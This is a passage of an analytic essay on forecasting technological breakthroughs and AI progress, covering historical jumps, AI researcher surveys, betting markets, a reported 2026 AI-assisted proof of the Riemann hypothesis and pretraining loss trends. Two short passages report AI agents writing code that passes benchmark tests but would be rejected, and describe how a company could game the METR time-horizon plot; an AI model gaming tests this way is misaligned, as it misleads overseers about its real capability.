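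The measured size of other jumps depends even more on which trend curve they are compared with. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in 1858, was about 400 years ahead of a simple trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve that allowed for the faster growth of naval ships.

Some jumps were visible in advance to anyone watching the right measurement. In 1919 an aeroplane first crossed the Atlantic non-stop, about four times as fast as the best liners. Aeroplanes had been gaining speed and range for years, but this did not affect the record for crossing the ocean until one could fly the whole way. Someone could have anticipated the jump by following the range of aeroplanes, but not by following ships alone. No earlier trend in explosives would have given similar warning of nuclear weapons, which used a different source of energy.

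Large jumps occurred about once per thousand years of a trend's history, which implies roughly a 1% chance per decade for a single trend. AI Impacts (2019) acknowledges that its case studies are "heavily skewed" towards large jumps, so the rate for ordinary technologies is probably lower. A technology's importance was also a poor guide to whether it would cause a jump. Penicillin caused no clear jump in any of the measures of syphilis the group examined, partly because treatment was already improving quickly.

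A jump may itself be a warning sign. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of those a change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. Protein structure prediction fits the pattern, with an unusual gain in 2018 and a larger one in 2020. AlQuraishi had good reasons to treat the first gain as partly a one-off, but the pattern suggests giving more weight to the chance of another gain.

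### Who did best, and on which question

The inner circle was best at identifying the remaining obstacles. Chanute and Wilbur Wright both named balance as an obstacle to flight, and Fermi's group knew by the summer of 1942 that a large enough pile would work. They judged their own chances of success much less reliably. Cockcroft was 90% certain about ZETA, Fleischmann expected cold fusion to be easy to use, and Szilard gave up on the chain reaction the month chemists discovered fission. Their knowledge also helped little when the advance came from outside their circle, as the other protein researchers found in 2020.

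Experts in adjacent fields did best at checking existing claims. Nuclear physicists rejected cold fusion in less than six weeks, while a state government was funding more research on it. Adjacent experts were less useful for anticipating new ideas, because they had little reason to work through a possibility their field had dismissed.

Outsiders made some of the most impressive predictions. H. G. Wells expected a successful aeroplane before 1950, and Gernsback foresaw the pocket radio. But judging either of them fairly would require counting all their other predictions.

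No group predicted dates reliably. Where a measured trend and a known target both existed, extending the trend was probably the best method, but it still predicted that accurate protein structures would arrive at least two years later than they did. Wise found that predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. Chanute, for example, who understood better than almost anyone what a flying machine needed, expected it to carry no more than ten passengers.

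## Forecasts on record before advances in AI

Historians have to infer the probabilities experts gave to flight and fission from their letters and remarks. In AI, thousands of people have recorded their probabilities in advance, and many of the questions now have answers. However, most of what survives from the field's early decades is quotations.

### How optimistic were the founders?

AI researchers' reputation for promising too much rests largely on predictions from the 1950s and 1960s. To check it, Muehlhauser (2016) read or skimmed several histories of the field, then tracked down many of the original predictions and read them in context. He also tried to imagine how he would have judged the optimists and their critics at the time. He guessed that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, the most substantial early critic, would have persuaded him, but said he could not be confident.

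Some of AI's founders predicted advances decades too early. In 1957 Herbert Simon said that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that if anyone built a really useful artificial brain within a century, it would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, which meant between 1972 and 1989. By 1970 he expected a machine cleverer than any human in about 1994, give or take ten years.

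Other famous examples are weaker. Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". In the same passage, he listed work that people would keep because machines would be relatively bad at it, including some manual jobs and some kinds of problem solving. He was distinguishing what machines could do from what it would be economical to have them do, and most people who quote him leave out the economic point.

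In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. The reporter also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and described a Stanford robot exploring the moon, though it could barely get down a straight corridor. Minsky later recalled agreeing with his colleague John McCarthy's joking estimate that intelligent machines would arrive in "four to four hundred years", but the earliest source Muehlhauser found for Minsky endorsing it dates from 1981. Minsky's expectation in 1970 is best recorded as disputed. His own 1967 prediction, that researchers would "substantially" solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation, is better evidence that he was optimistic.

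The only early survey, from 1972, covered 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. About 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later still, so the median forecast was between 1992 and 2022. These forecasts are much more cautious than the famous quotations, but the survey came at the end of the optimistic period, which Muehlhauser dates from 1956 to 1973, and some respondents may have been more hopeful in 1965. He thinks the leaders were too optimistic, but that popular accounts exaggerate by how much. After about 1973, few experts publicly discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect.

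### What AI researchers expected in 2016 and 2022

Katja Grace's surveys of AI researchers are a much better record because they repeat the same questions in different years. In the 2016 survey, 352 researchers predicted dates for 32 milestones. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares the median dates from the 2016 and 2022 surveys with what had happened by about the start of 2023. The last row of the table uses a later outcome.

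| Milestone | Median date, 2016 survey | Median date, 2022 survey | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | 2021–22 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |
| Beat the best Go players after training on only 50,000 games | 2024–25 | 2032 | Not by 2023 |
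| Prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2037 | By September 2026 |

A program had already beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, so the survey asked about the harder feat of winning with no more practice than a human gets.

The 2016 researchers' forecasts looked very good at first. Six milestones came before their median date and six came after, and only Angry Birds fell outside their 90% range. The 2022 researchers' forecasts did badly. Nine milestones came earlier than they expected, and they had given eight of those less than a 10% chance of coming so early. Some, including the poker win, had happened before the survey began. Three months after the survey closed, ChatGPT reached five more milestones that the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years.

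This contrast is partly due to when the check was made. The earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024, so no milestone could have been late by the start of 2023. The misses outside the 90% range are more informative, since well-calibrated forecasters would have had about three at most among 32 milestones. But those misses were not independent, because a single program caused five of them.

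Alexander suspects that the researchers gave a number of years that sounded reasonable instead of working out a date. Over the six years between the surveys, the predicted date for the median milestone moved three years later. If people had been predicting fixed dates, it would not have moved without new evidence, and if they had always said "about ten years", it would have moved six years.

Mathematics was the main exception. Between 2016 and 2022, the median forecast for when AI would produce publishable theorems moved 29 years closer. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026, *After Math*). The 2016 median was therefore at least 40 years too late, and the 2022 median was still at least 11 years too late.

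### Test scores, medals and robotaxis

Shorter-term forecasts by people with money at stake were also inaccurate. In August 2021, forecasters predicted the best scores AI would reach by June 2022 on MATH, a set of math competition problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that they expected 12.7% on MATH, where the best model scored 50.3%, and 57.1% on MMLU, where the best model scored 67.5%. Progress was somewhat slower than they expected on a third test, which measured whether image recognition could resist deliberate tampering.

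The Metaculus AI progress tournament shows the same mixture on a larger scale. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analyses the 69 of the tournament's 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. Most of the questions had numerical answers, and forecasters assigned probabilities across the range of possible values. Prieto checked where the true value fell in each of these distributions. If forecasters were unbiased, about a tenth of the true values would fall in each tenth of the distribution, whereas if they were too cautious about progress, the true values would cluster near the top.

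Prieto found no bias across all the questions combined, because two errors cancelled out. Forecasters had underestimated scores on AI tests and overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. The overestimates may have little to do with AI, since one of the computing measures ranked supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and counts of papers over six months depend on conference deadlines. Overall, the forecasts only narrowly beat a method that treats every value in the allowed range as equally likely.

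Forecasts of whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the hardest contest for school students, are unusually easy to score. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), the AI researcher Paul Christiano put the chance of this happening by 2025 at about 8%, and quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky's "at least 16%". In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts gave 8.6% and superforecasters, who have exceptional forecasting records, gave 2.3%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the standard in July 2025. Yudkowsky had also thought this unlikely, but his probability was about seven times the superforecasters'.

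Forecasts about self-driving cars, by contrast, were too optimistic. In April 2019 Elon Musk told investors that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road the next year. In the last quarter of 2024, self-driving cars provided an estimated 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips, counting only those of Tesla's rival Waymo, according to FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster interviewed there, compares this kind of technology to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly, because a company has to expand city by city and satisfy one regulator after another.

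### Before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that the nontrivial zeros of a certain function, which determine where the prime numbers lie, all have a real part of ½. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of this conjecture, known as the Riemann hypothesis, that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. The next day independent mathematicians confirmed that every step was valid.

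The event counts as having happened once independent checkers accept a complete proof. The inner circle is Alpöge and his colleagues at Anthropic, and the adjacent experts are number theorists elsewhere. Forecasters are a third group, and they recorded the most numerical forecasts.

Their numbers come from Metaculus, from Manifold, where people bet play money, and from LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. The main betting question is Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* Mathematicians gave their views in Scientific American's *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve*, from May 2026, and in Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, which was online by mid-August. Two accounts written days after the proof preserve some of the last forecasts: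 Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, and Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*

The grades follow the scale used for the invented lamp, where 1 is a dated private document and 6 is a quotation with no traceable source. LEAP's question covers all seven Millennium Prize Problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000. One was already solved when the question was asked.

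| Date | Who | Stated expectation | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry | "Misleading" to suggest that AI might solve it | 3 |
| June 2025 | President of the Clay Institute | AI "very far away" from saying anything serious about the prize problems | 4 |
| August–September 2025 | 277 experts on the LEAP panel | AI solves a prize problem, or substantially helps: 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 | 3 |
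| October 2025 | Manifold bettors | 14% chance of a proof by 2028 | 3 |
| November 2025 | 21 Metaculus forecasters | Proof in December 2059 | 3 |
| February 2026 | Manifold bettors | 25% chance of a proof by 2028 | 3 |
| May 2026 | Alex Kontorovich, Rutgers University | "Nothing is happening", and he expected nothing to | 4 |
| July 2026 | Metaculus forecasters | Proof in the 2040s | 3 |
| August 2026 | James Maynard, University of Oxford | "No pathway" from Claude's latest approaches to a proof | 4 |
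| October 2026 | Terence Tao, mathematician | Proof in 2050 | 6 |
| Mid-November 2026 | Metaculus forecasters | Proof in 2035 | 3 |

The doubt was about when the Riemann hypothesis would be settled. In December 2024, the 63 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the Riemann Hypothesis be proved true* gave a 92% chance that the hypothesis would turn out true if anyone settled it by 2100.

Several of these forecasts depended on when a proof would be recognised or published, so they don't directly show when forecasters expected AI to find one. LEAP's question counted only solutions recognised by the Clay Institute, which waits at least two years after publication. Mayland therefore gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. AI produced solutions to two prize problems in 2026, the Navier–Stokes solution and the Riemann proof, but neither can count before late 2028, so his 2% will probably score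 very well. The Manifold question required publication in a prestigious journal, so its bettors may have thought a proof itself more likely than 14%.

Small betting markets are also unreliable. In July 2025, bettors on Manifold's *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* gave a 31% chance to the years 2025 to 2029. That same month, the figure was 55% on another Manifold question with nearly the same wording. The two questions had 53 and 46 traders, and differed mainly in how far into the future their later options ran.

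Sceptics had also been right for a long time. In November 2024, Metaculus users gave a 1% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem before July 2025 (*Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, by clearthis and Caracoa). In December 2025, the 178 traders on Manifold's *Will an AI model write the proof to the Riemann Hypothesis* gave a 1% chance that one would do so by the end of that month. Neither happened, so anyone who judged forecasters by such questions would have come to trust those who always gave low probabilities.

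The pessimists on LEAP's panel argued from the base rate, since mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. They also thought that known techniques were enough for Olympiad problems, whereas a prize problem needs new concepts that language models could not supply. The optimists expected steady improvements to be enough, especially because computers can check proofs. Many cited a January 2025 statement by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that his company was close to solving a prize problem, within "a year or year and a half". Press coverage later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. His timeline ended in about July 2026, two months before OpenAI's solution.

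### The last four months

In the summer of 2026, an unreleased version of Claude raised the proven minimum share of the Riemann zeta function's zeros that have a real part of ½ from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic staff had asked it to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, but it soon gave up on that and turned to this related question. The improvement came after some 650 failed ideas. Maynard thought the result contained a real new idea but that no such approach could prove the hypothesis, because even a proof for 100% of the zeros, in the sense used here, could leave out a tiny minority.

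Maynard may well have been right about those approaches, but the successful proof seems to have come from elsewhere. According to Mowshowitz, Alpöge's timeline begins with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends on 16 November with a proof of a more general hypothesis. Maynard's judgement resembles Rutherford's on proton beams. It was sound about the methods he had been asked about but gave little guidance on whether another would appear.

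That 6 October announcement was part of a release of 722 manuscripts, each solving a known open problem. One concerned the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which says that the zeros keep some fixed distance from the line where the real part is 1. Mathematicians had already said that such a result would matter. A problem list from the American Institute of Mathematics gives, as an example of progress towards the full hypothesis, a proof that no zero has a real part greater than 0.99999.

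Compared with the earlier cases, this was a strong signal. AI had just produced a kind of partial result that specialists had named beforehand, and had solved another prize problem a month earlier. The Metaculus date moved from the 2040s in July to 2035 by mid-November, still nine years too late. Mowshowitz points out that many users do not keep their forecasts up to date, so the active ones probably expected a proof somewhat before 2035, though still well after 2026. A historian could test this by separating the forecasts entered after 6 October from the older ones.

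Häggström took the 2050 estimate attributed to Tao from someone else's social-media post, so it gets the lowest grade until somebody traces Tao's own words. A later description of Tao's position shows how fast hindsight sets in. Ten days after the proof, McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, wrote that Tao "saw this coming", citing an interview in which Tao said mathematics was entering an industrial era of large-scale work. That is a forecast of how mathematicians will work, and someone could make it while expecting the Riemann hypothesis to remain unproved until 2050.

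Claude's own forecast was worse than anyone's. In an exchange that the forecaster Peter Wildeford posted, it put the chance of a proof within a 40-day window at 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". It later said its main mistake was failing to consider that an existing proof might have prompted the question. A model trained only on text from before an event can be nearly free of hindsight, like the vintage models, and still forecast poorly.

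Little is known about what the inner circle expected. Anthropic's decision to set Claude on the problem shows only that it gave success at least a small probability, because the attempt required few resources compared with the value of a proof. Alpöge's letter describing his progress came out with the result, so it is a recollection, though from only days or weeks later. The best evidence would be dated messages within the company and Alpöge's conversations with Claude from October. Within about a week of the proof, betting prices for someone settling P versus NP, another prize problem, before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50%, which Mowshowitz considers an overreaction.

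### Matrix multiplication and ARC-AGI-3

Mathematicians correctly believed that the Riemann hypothesis was true but misjudged when it would be proved. Many were wrong about the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how fast the work of multiplying two large square grids of numbers grows with their size. The schoolbook method has an exponent of 3, and decades of research had lowered the best known value to about 2.37. Many researchers expected the true value to be 2.

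Papers written long before the outcome show that expectation. *Group-theoretic Algorithms for Matrix Multiplication* (Cohn, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2005) put forward two conjectures, either of which would have implied an exponent of 2. According to *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026), OpenAI published a method with an exponent of 9/4 in October 2026, and on 24 November it released an AI-generated proof that no method can do better. The October result lowered the exponent again, as researchers expected, so someone who checked their beliefs against that result alone would have thought them confirmed.

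A published conjecture is weaker evidence of belief than it looks, because mathematicians also publish conjectures to give others something to try to prove or disprove. To measure how sure the field was, a historian would need to find researchers who gave odds on 2 or spent years looking for a lower bound above 2.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover. When it launched in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle, while the leading AI models scored under 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models. Mowshowitz quotes both figures in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

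The March score is a measurement and doesn't show what score anyone expected by the end of the year. How accurate any forecast from that month turns out to be also depends heavily on which setup counts. Suppose someone gave a 10% chance that a model would pass 90% by the end of November. The forecast's Brier score is 0.81 with the adapted setup, where a model did pass 90%, and 0.01 with the standard setup, where the best of these scores was 79%, by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Going from under 1% to 70% in eight months is very fast progress on either setup, and it fits Prieto's finding that forecasters tend to underestimate test scores.

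### Who was closest

People who already expected AI to improve quickly made the most accurate forecasts about tests and mathematics. Yudkowsky gave the highest of the four probabilities for the Olympiad medal, and the optimistic quarter of LEAP's experts gave AI at least an even chance of helping to solve a prize problem by 2030. Matthews writes in *The AI people have been right a lot* that forecasts for 2025 by Wildeford and the researcher Ajeya Cotra were very accurate, except that they underestimated AI companies' revenue. Matthews, a former journalist, dismissed such people in 2015, which makes his praise more credible, but he now works for a funder that has long supported work on AI risk. He also chose his examples after seeing how they turned out.

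A forecaster's enthusiasm alone did not indicate whether a forecast would be accurate. Good expected an intelligence explosion in 1978, and Musk's robotaxis did not arrive on time. Musk and Hassabis both ran companies, had private information and had a reason to sound hopeful, but only Hassabis's date was nearly right. He was partly lucky, since another company announced the solution first.

Superforecasters did worst on the Olympiad and about the same as other experts on the prize problems, where both groups gave roughly 20% for 2030. They tend to start from base rates, which hurt their Olympiad forecasts because AI was improving unusually fast at that task. This approach may work better for robotaxis, which Mayland forecasts will make 2.2% of American ride-hailing trips in 2027, while the median expert forecasts 7.3%.

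Number theorists gave hardly any warning that someone was about to prove the Riemann hypothesis, though they gave the most precise account of why it was hard. A handful of bettors on Manifold made the closest forecast specifically about the hypothesis, raising the chance of a proof by 2028 from 14% to 25% between October 2025 and February 2026. The market used play money and had about 20 traders.

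## Whether the signals carry over to judging AI progress

In a 2017 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky used the stories about Wilbur Wright and Enrico Fermi to argue that people should not expect a clear warning before artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. The essay is the best-known attempt to draw a lesson about AI from earlier technological surprises.

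### The argument that there will be no fire alarm

Yudkowsky started from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time. Students sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reported it only 10% of the time, and in five of eight groups of three real students, nobody reacted. Yudkowsky took this to mean that people hide their worry to avoid looking foolish, and then find each other's calm reassuring. A fire alarm solves this problem because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it.

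Eliezer Yudkowsky expected many signs that AGI was approaching, but none that would be generally accepted as a warning. He argued from history that even the people closest to a breakthrough often think it is decades away a few years before it happens. He also argued that the timing of a breakthrough depends on what the best-informed team knows, so an average specialist who can't see how to achieve it has learned little about when it will happen. Specialists tend to judge the difficulty by their own struggles with current tools, although machine learning tools improve quickly.

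Finally, Yudkowsky doubted that most confident forecasts rested on any model of progress. At a conference, he asked a panel of prominent researchers to name the least impressive feat they were very confident AI could not achieve within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. He concluded that no sign short of AGI itself would persuade everyone, so people who wait for such a sign before preparing will start too late.

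The two stories behind the historical premise are weaker than Yudkowsky made them sound. Wright's fifty years and Fermi's 10% are both recollections, and a witness reported Fermi's figure two decades later. Yudkowsky also believed that Fermi had said, about two years before the first reactor, that fission power was fifty years off, but he had lost the source, so that remark belongs in the lowest grade of evidence. Other examples are better documented. Szilard wrote to withdraw his patent in the same month that chemists detected fission, and days before the Riemann hypothesis was proved, Metaculus forecasters still didn't expect a proof until 2035.

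The idea that people would not agree on a sign has firmer support. The Wrights flew in 1903, but much of the public did not believe it until 1908.

Critics can fairly object that Yudkowsky selected his cases. Both are successes whose inventors had been pessimistic, whereas John Cockcroft's 90% confidence in the ZETA fusion machine would have supported the opposite conclusion. Yudkowsky partly anticipated this objection when he wrote that people also said "fifty years" when an advance really was fifty years away, and that the two situations feel the same to the people in them. On this view, an expert's distant date is weak evidence about whether an advance is near, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. A few examples can make that plausible, but measuring the ratio would require counting predictions across many successes and failures.

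The pessimists may also have made no mistake. Suppose a breakthrough has a one in 20 chance of arriving each year, like rolling a 1 on a 20-sided die. The expected wait is always 20 years, even just before the successful roll. A forecaster who says "20 years" every time is correct about the average wait, even though the chance of success in the next two years is always 1 − 0.95², or about 10%. Unlike dice rolls, research usually produces evidence along the way, such as Fermi's measurements in 1942.

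Katja Grace, who leads the surveys of AI researchers, replied in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021) that people often deal with serious risks without anything like an alarm. Events in 2026 lend some support to both views. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic have each written publicly about measures that could help pace the most advanced AI, without waiting for everyone to agree that AGI was close. But there is still no agreement about when AGI will arrive.

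### Demonstrations and named obstacles

Some signals from earlier cases are easy to observe for AI but uninformative. The human brain proves that general intelligence is possible, as birds proved that flight was, but we can't infer from it when machines will have it. Companies are spending heavily on AI, but governments also spent heavily on fusion, which has yet to produce commercial power.

The best of the earlier signals was probably a repeatable result that removed an obstacle specialists had already named. Such results are harder to interpret in AI, as Yudkowsky explained in the same essay. Nobody knows in advance how much intelligence a task requires, so the first impressive tasks that machines master will tend to be the ones people had most overestimated. Some people thought that beating the world chess champion would require progress towards general intelligence. The chess computer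 Deep Blue did it in 1997 with methods that were of little use outside chess, so its win mainly showed that chess required less general intelligence than they had thought.

An observer can partly correct for this by checking whether the system also does well at tasks its makers weren't aiming at. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is stronger evidence of AI progress than Deep Blue's victory because it came from Claude, a general-purpose model, although a mathematician guided it. The result also can't collapse as cold fusion did, since anyone can rerun the computer check.

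Most claims about AI have no such check. For example, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported in its *Notes* in March 2026 that recent AI agents had written code that passed a popular benchmark's automatic tests, but that the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of it. A benchmark score can therefore reflect a real improvement and still overstate how useful the system is.

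### Measured rates of improvement

Nobody in 1903 or 1939 had anything like the measurements now available for AI. One of the newest is pretraining loss, which is how surprised a model is, on average, by each token of text it has not seen. It is closely related to the bits per byte used to test vintage models. If L is the loss in natural logarithms,

perplexity = e^L,

which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. A lower loss means better prediction.

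In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's internal record of this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed it for METR. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, perplexity fell 2% a year in the first period and 14% a year in the second.

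The steeper rate is about seven times the earlier one, but it is based on only about nine months of models. Over the four years to November 2026, the two rates average to a fall of about 0.05 a year, roughly double the earlier rate. As with explosives and steamships, the size of the jump depends on the trend the researcher compares it with.

The change may also have an ordinary explanation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a page on the forum LessWrong, points out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described a model from about March 2026 as the result of two years of research coming together. On this account, the steep line mostly reflects delayed progress arriving at once, and the decline should slow again once OpenAI has caught up.

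Mohammed AlQuraishi had similar reasons to treat AlphaFold's 2018 gain as partly a one-off, but the next gain was even larger. So even if gw's explanation is right about 2026, it may not hold for 2027.

Some of the change may not be real. A model's loss per token depends on how its software divides text into tokens, and OpenAI changed that method between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this. It also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. The blog's author doubts that, but notes that OpenAI admits the test sample is small.

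Even an accurate loss figure leaves out much of what makes a model capable. After pretraining, companies use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, to teach it skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. Their losses were about the same, but they scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, also had similar losses. Anyone who judged progress by loss alone would have thought that OpenAI made almost none from 2023 to late 2025. Contact scores would have misled observers of protein research in the same way in 2020.

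The timing looks different on broader measures of capability, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. According to a comment by the blogger nostalgebraist on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the best models' rate of improvement on the index roughly doubled in 2024, when OpenAI introduced models trained to reason at length. Anthropic's own rate doubled only in late 2025. On this reading, each company sped up once, at a different time, and the industry has not kept accelerating.

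Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up in three of its four measures. In the fourth, models had only five attempts at writing working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions, so the acceleration may be limited to the kinds of tasks companies train models to do.

The loss figures show a sharp break in 2026, but two capability indexes do not. METR's proposed explanation is that models may differ in how much they benefit from producing longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR calls this a hypothesis and published it in a note that had less review than its usual research.

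METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of software task that a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. It is easier to understand than loss but imprecise. For OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes at a 50% success rate, with a plausible range from 75 minutes to almost six hours.

Companies can also train their models to do well on a public test. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR had published descriptions of its tasks, and that only 14 of them fell in an important range of task lengths, spanning a few hours. A company could buy training data for similar tasks and raise its score without improving much at other work. The Wrights could not have succeeded this way, because a machine that did well only in tests would still have crashed.

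The most serious limit on all these measures is that nobody knows what level AGI requires, whereas Octave Chanute knew roughly how light an aircraft engine had to be. When OpenAI published its chart, Yudkowsky wrote that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Such forecasts are useful for planning the next model, but they don't show an outsider what loss would be low enough for AGI. Measured rates of progress are therefore good evidence against the claim that progress has stopped, but much weaker evidence for any particular date for AGI.

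### Secrecy and unreleased models

Georgy Flerov had to infer secret work from the absence of published papers, but outsiders already know that AI companies have unreleased models. OpenAI's loss chart includes an unnamed internal model that predicts text better than any of the released ones. Cotra and Denain plotted this model but left it out when they fitted their trend.

The existence of unreleased models does little to distinguish real advances from hype, because a company normally has its next model for some time before releasing it, whether progress is fast or slow. A change in behaviour would be more informative, for instance if several companies that used to publish a measurement all stopped within a few months.

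Outsiders can sometimes estimate how much they are missing. METR has published a graph that includes unreleased Anthropic models under labels such as "Model 2", though it could share very little of the underlying data. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) noticed that two of these models had the same dates as public models and scored within 1.7 points of them. At the graph's trend of 29 points a year, that gap is about three weeks of progress. But dprkay believes the matching models are versions of each other, so the comparison doesn't show how far ahead the next generation is.

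Independent testers know more, but they can't always disclose it. METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. A historian should treat such a report as a public statement that may reflect the developer's interests as well as the tester's.

Pachocki's disclosure is more credible in one respect because, as he wrote, it gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. But a company can also benefit from appearing to pull ahead, so the disclosure was not purely against OpenAI's interest.

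### What insiders and outsiders expect

The people who build AI expect much more of it than the public does. In August 2026, Anthropic asked 1,334 of its staff and 10,980 American adults mostly the same questions, according to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the survey. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The Forecasting Research Institute had surveyed its panel of AI experts and superforecasters, along with members of the public, in April and May.

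| Who | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff | AI "will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030" | 91% expect it |
| US adults | The same | 39% expect it |
| Panel experts | AI completes software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, with 80% success | 50% chance by 2030 |
| Superforecasters | The same | 50% chance by 2028 |
| Public, in the panel's survey | The same | 50% chance by 2037 |
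| Panel experts | Before 2100, more than half the panel agrees that AGI exists | 80% chance, and if it happens, 2050 |
| Superforecasters | The same | 80% chance, and if it happens, 2047 |

The 2030 date from Anthropic's staff and the 2050 date from the outside experts refer to very different events, so the twenty years between them don't measure how much the two groups disagree. Someone could consistently expect a Nobel-level discovery in 2029 and AGI in 2050, because an AI could make one great discovery in chemistry and still be a poor accountant. To count as AGI for the panel, a commercial system must "outperform the 90th percentile professional human employee in every primarily non-physical occupation". It must do this on at least 90% of the useful tasks in each occupation and cost no more than five times as much as a person. More than half the panel must also agree that such a system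 exists.

The panel's date also depends on AGI arriving this century. The experts gave a 75% chance of arrival by 2065 if AGI arrives before 2100 at all. Given the 80% chance that it does, the overall chance of arrival by 2065 is 60%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5/0.8). That is halfway between the 50% chance for 2050 and the 75% chance for 2065, so a single forecaster with these views would give even odds of AGI by about 2057. This date is approximate because the published figures are medians of different answers.

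One of the biggest differences from flight and fission is that no single event marks the threshold for AI progress. A forecast about a "Nobel-level" discovery has no obvious judge. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, but some people might say that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis met that standard three months after Anthropic's survey. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from another group of forecasters, uses the term Automated Coder for an AI so useful that the leading company "would rather fire its human software engineers than forego AI usage for coding". This is more precise, but no company is likely to face exactly that choice, so somebody would still have to guess when the threshold had been reached.

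### How much weight to give insiders

The best argument for trusting insiders is that they see results before anyone else, as Fermi's group did in 1942. Anthropic's staff also have more experience of using AI well. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of Anthropic's staff said it cut the time needed for a suitable task to a quarter or less of the original, compared with 26% of other US adults.

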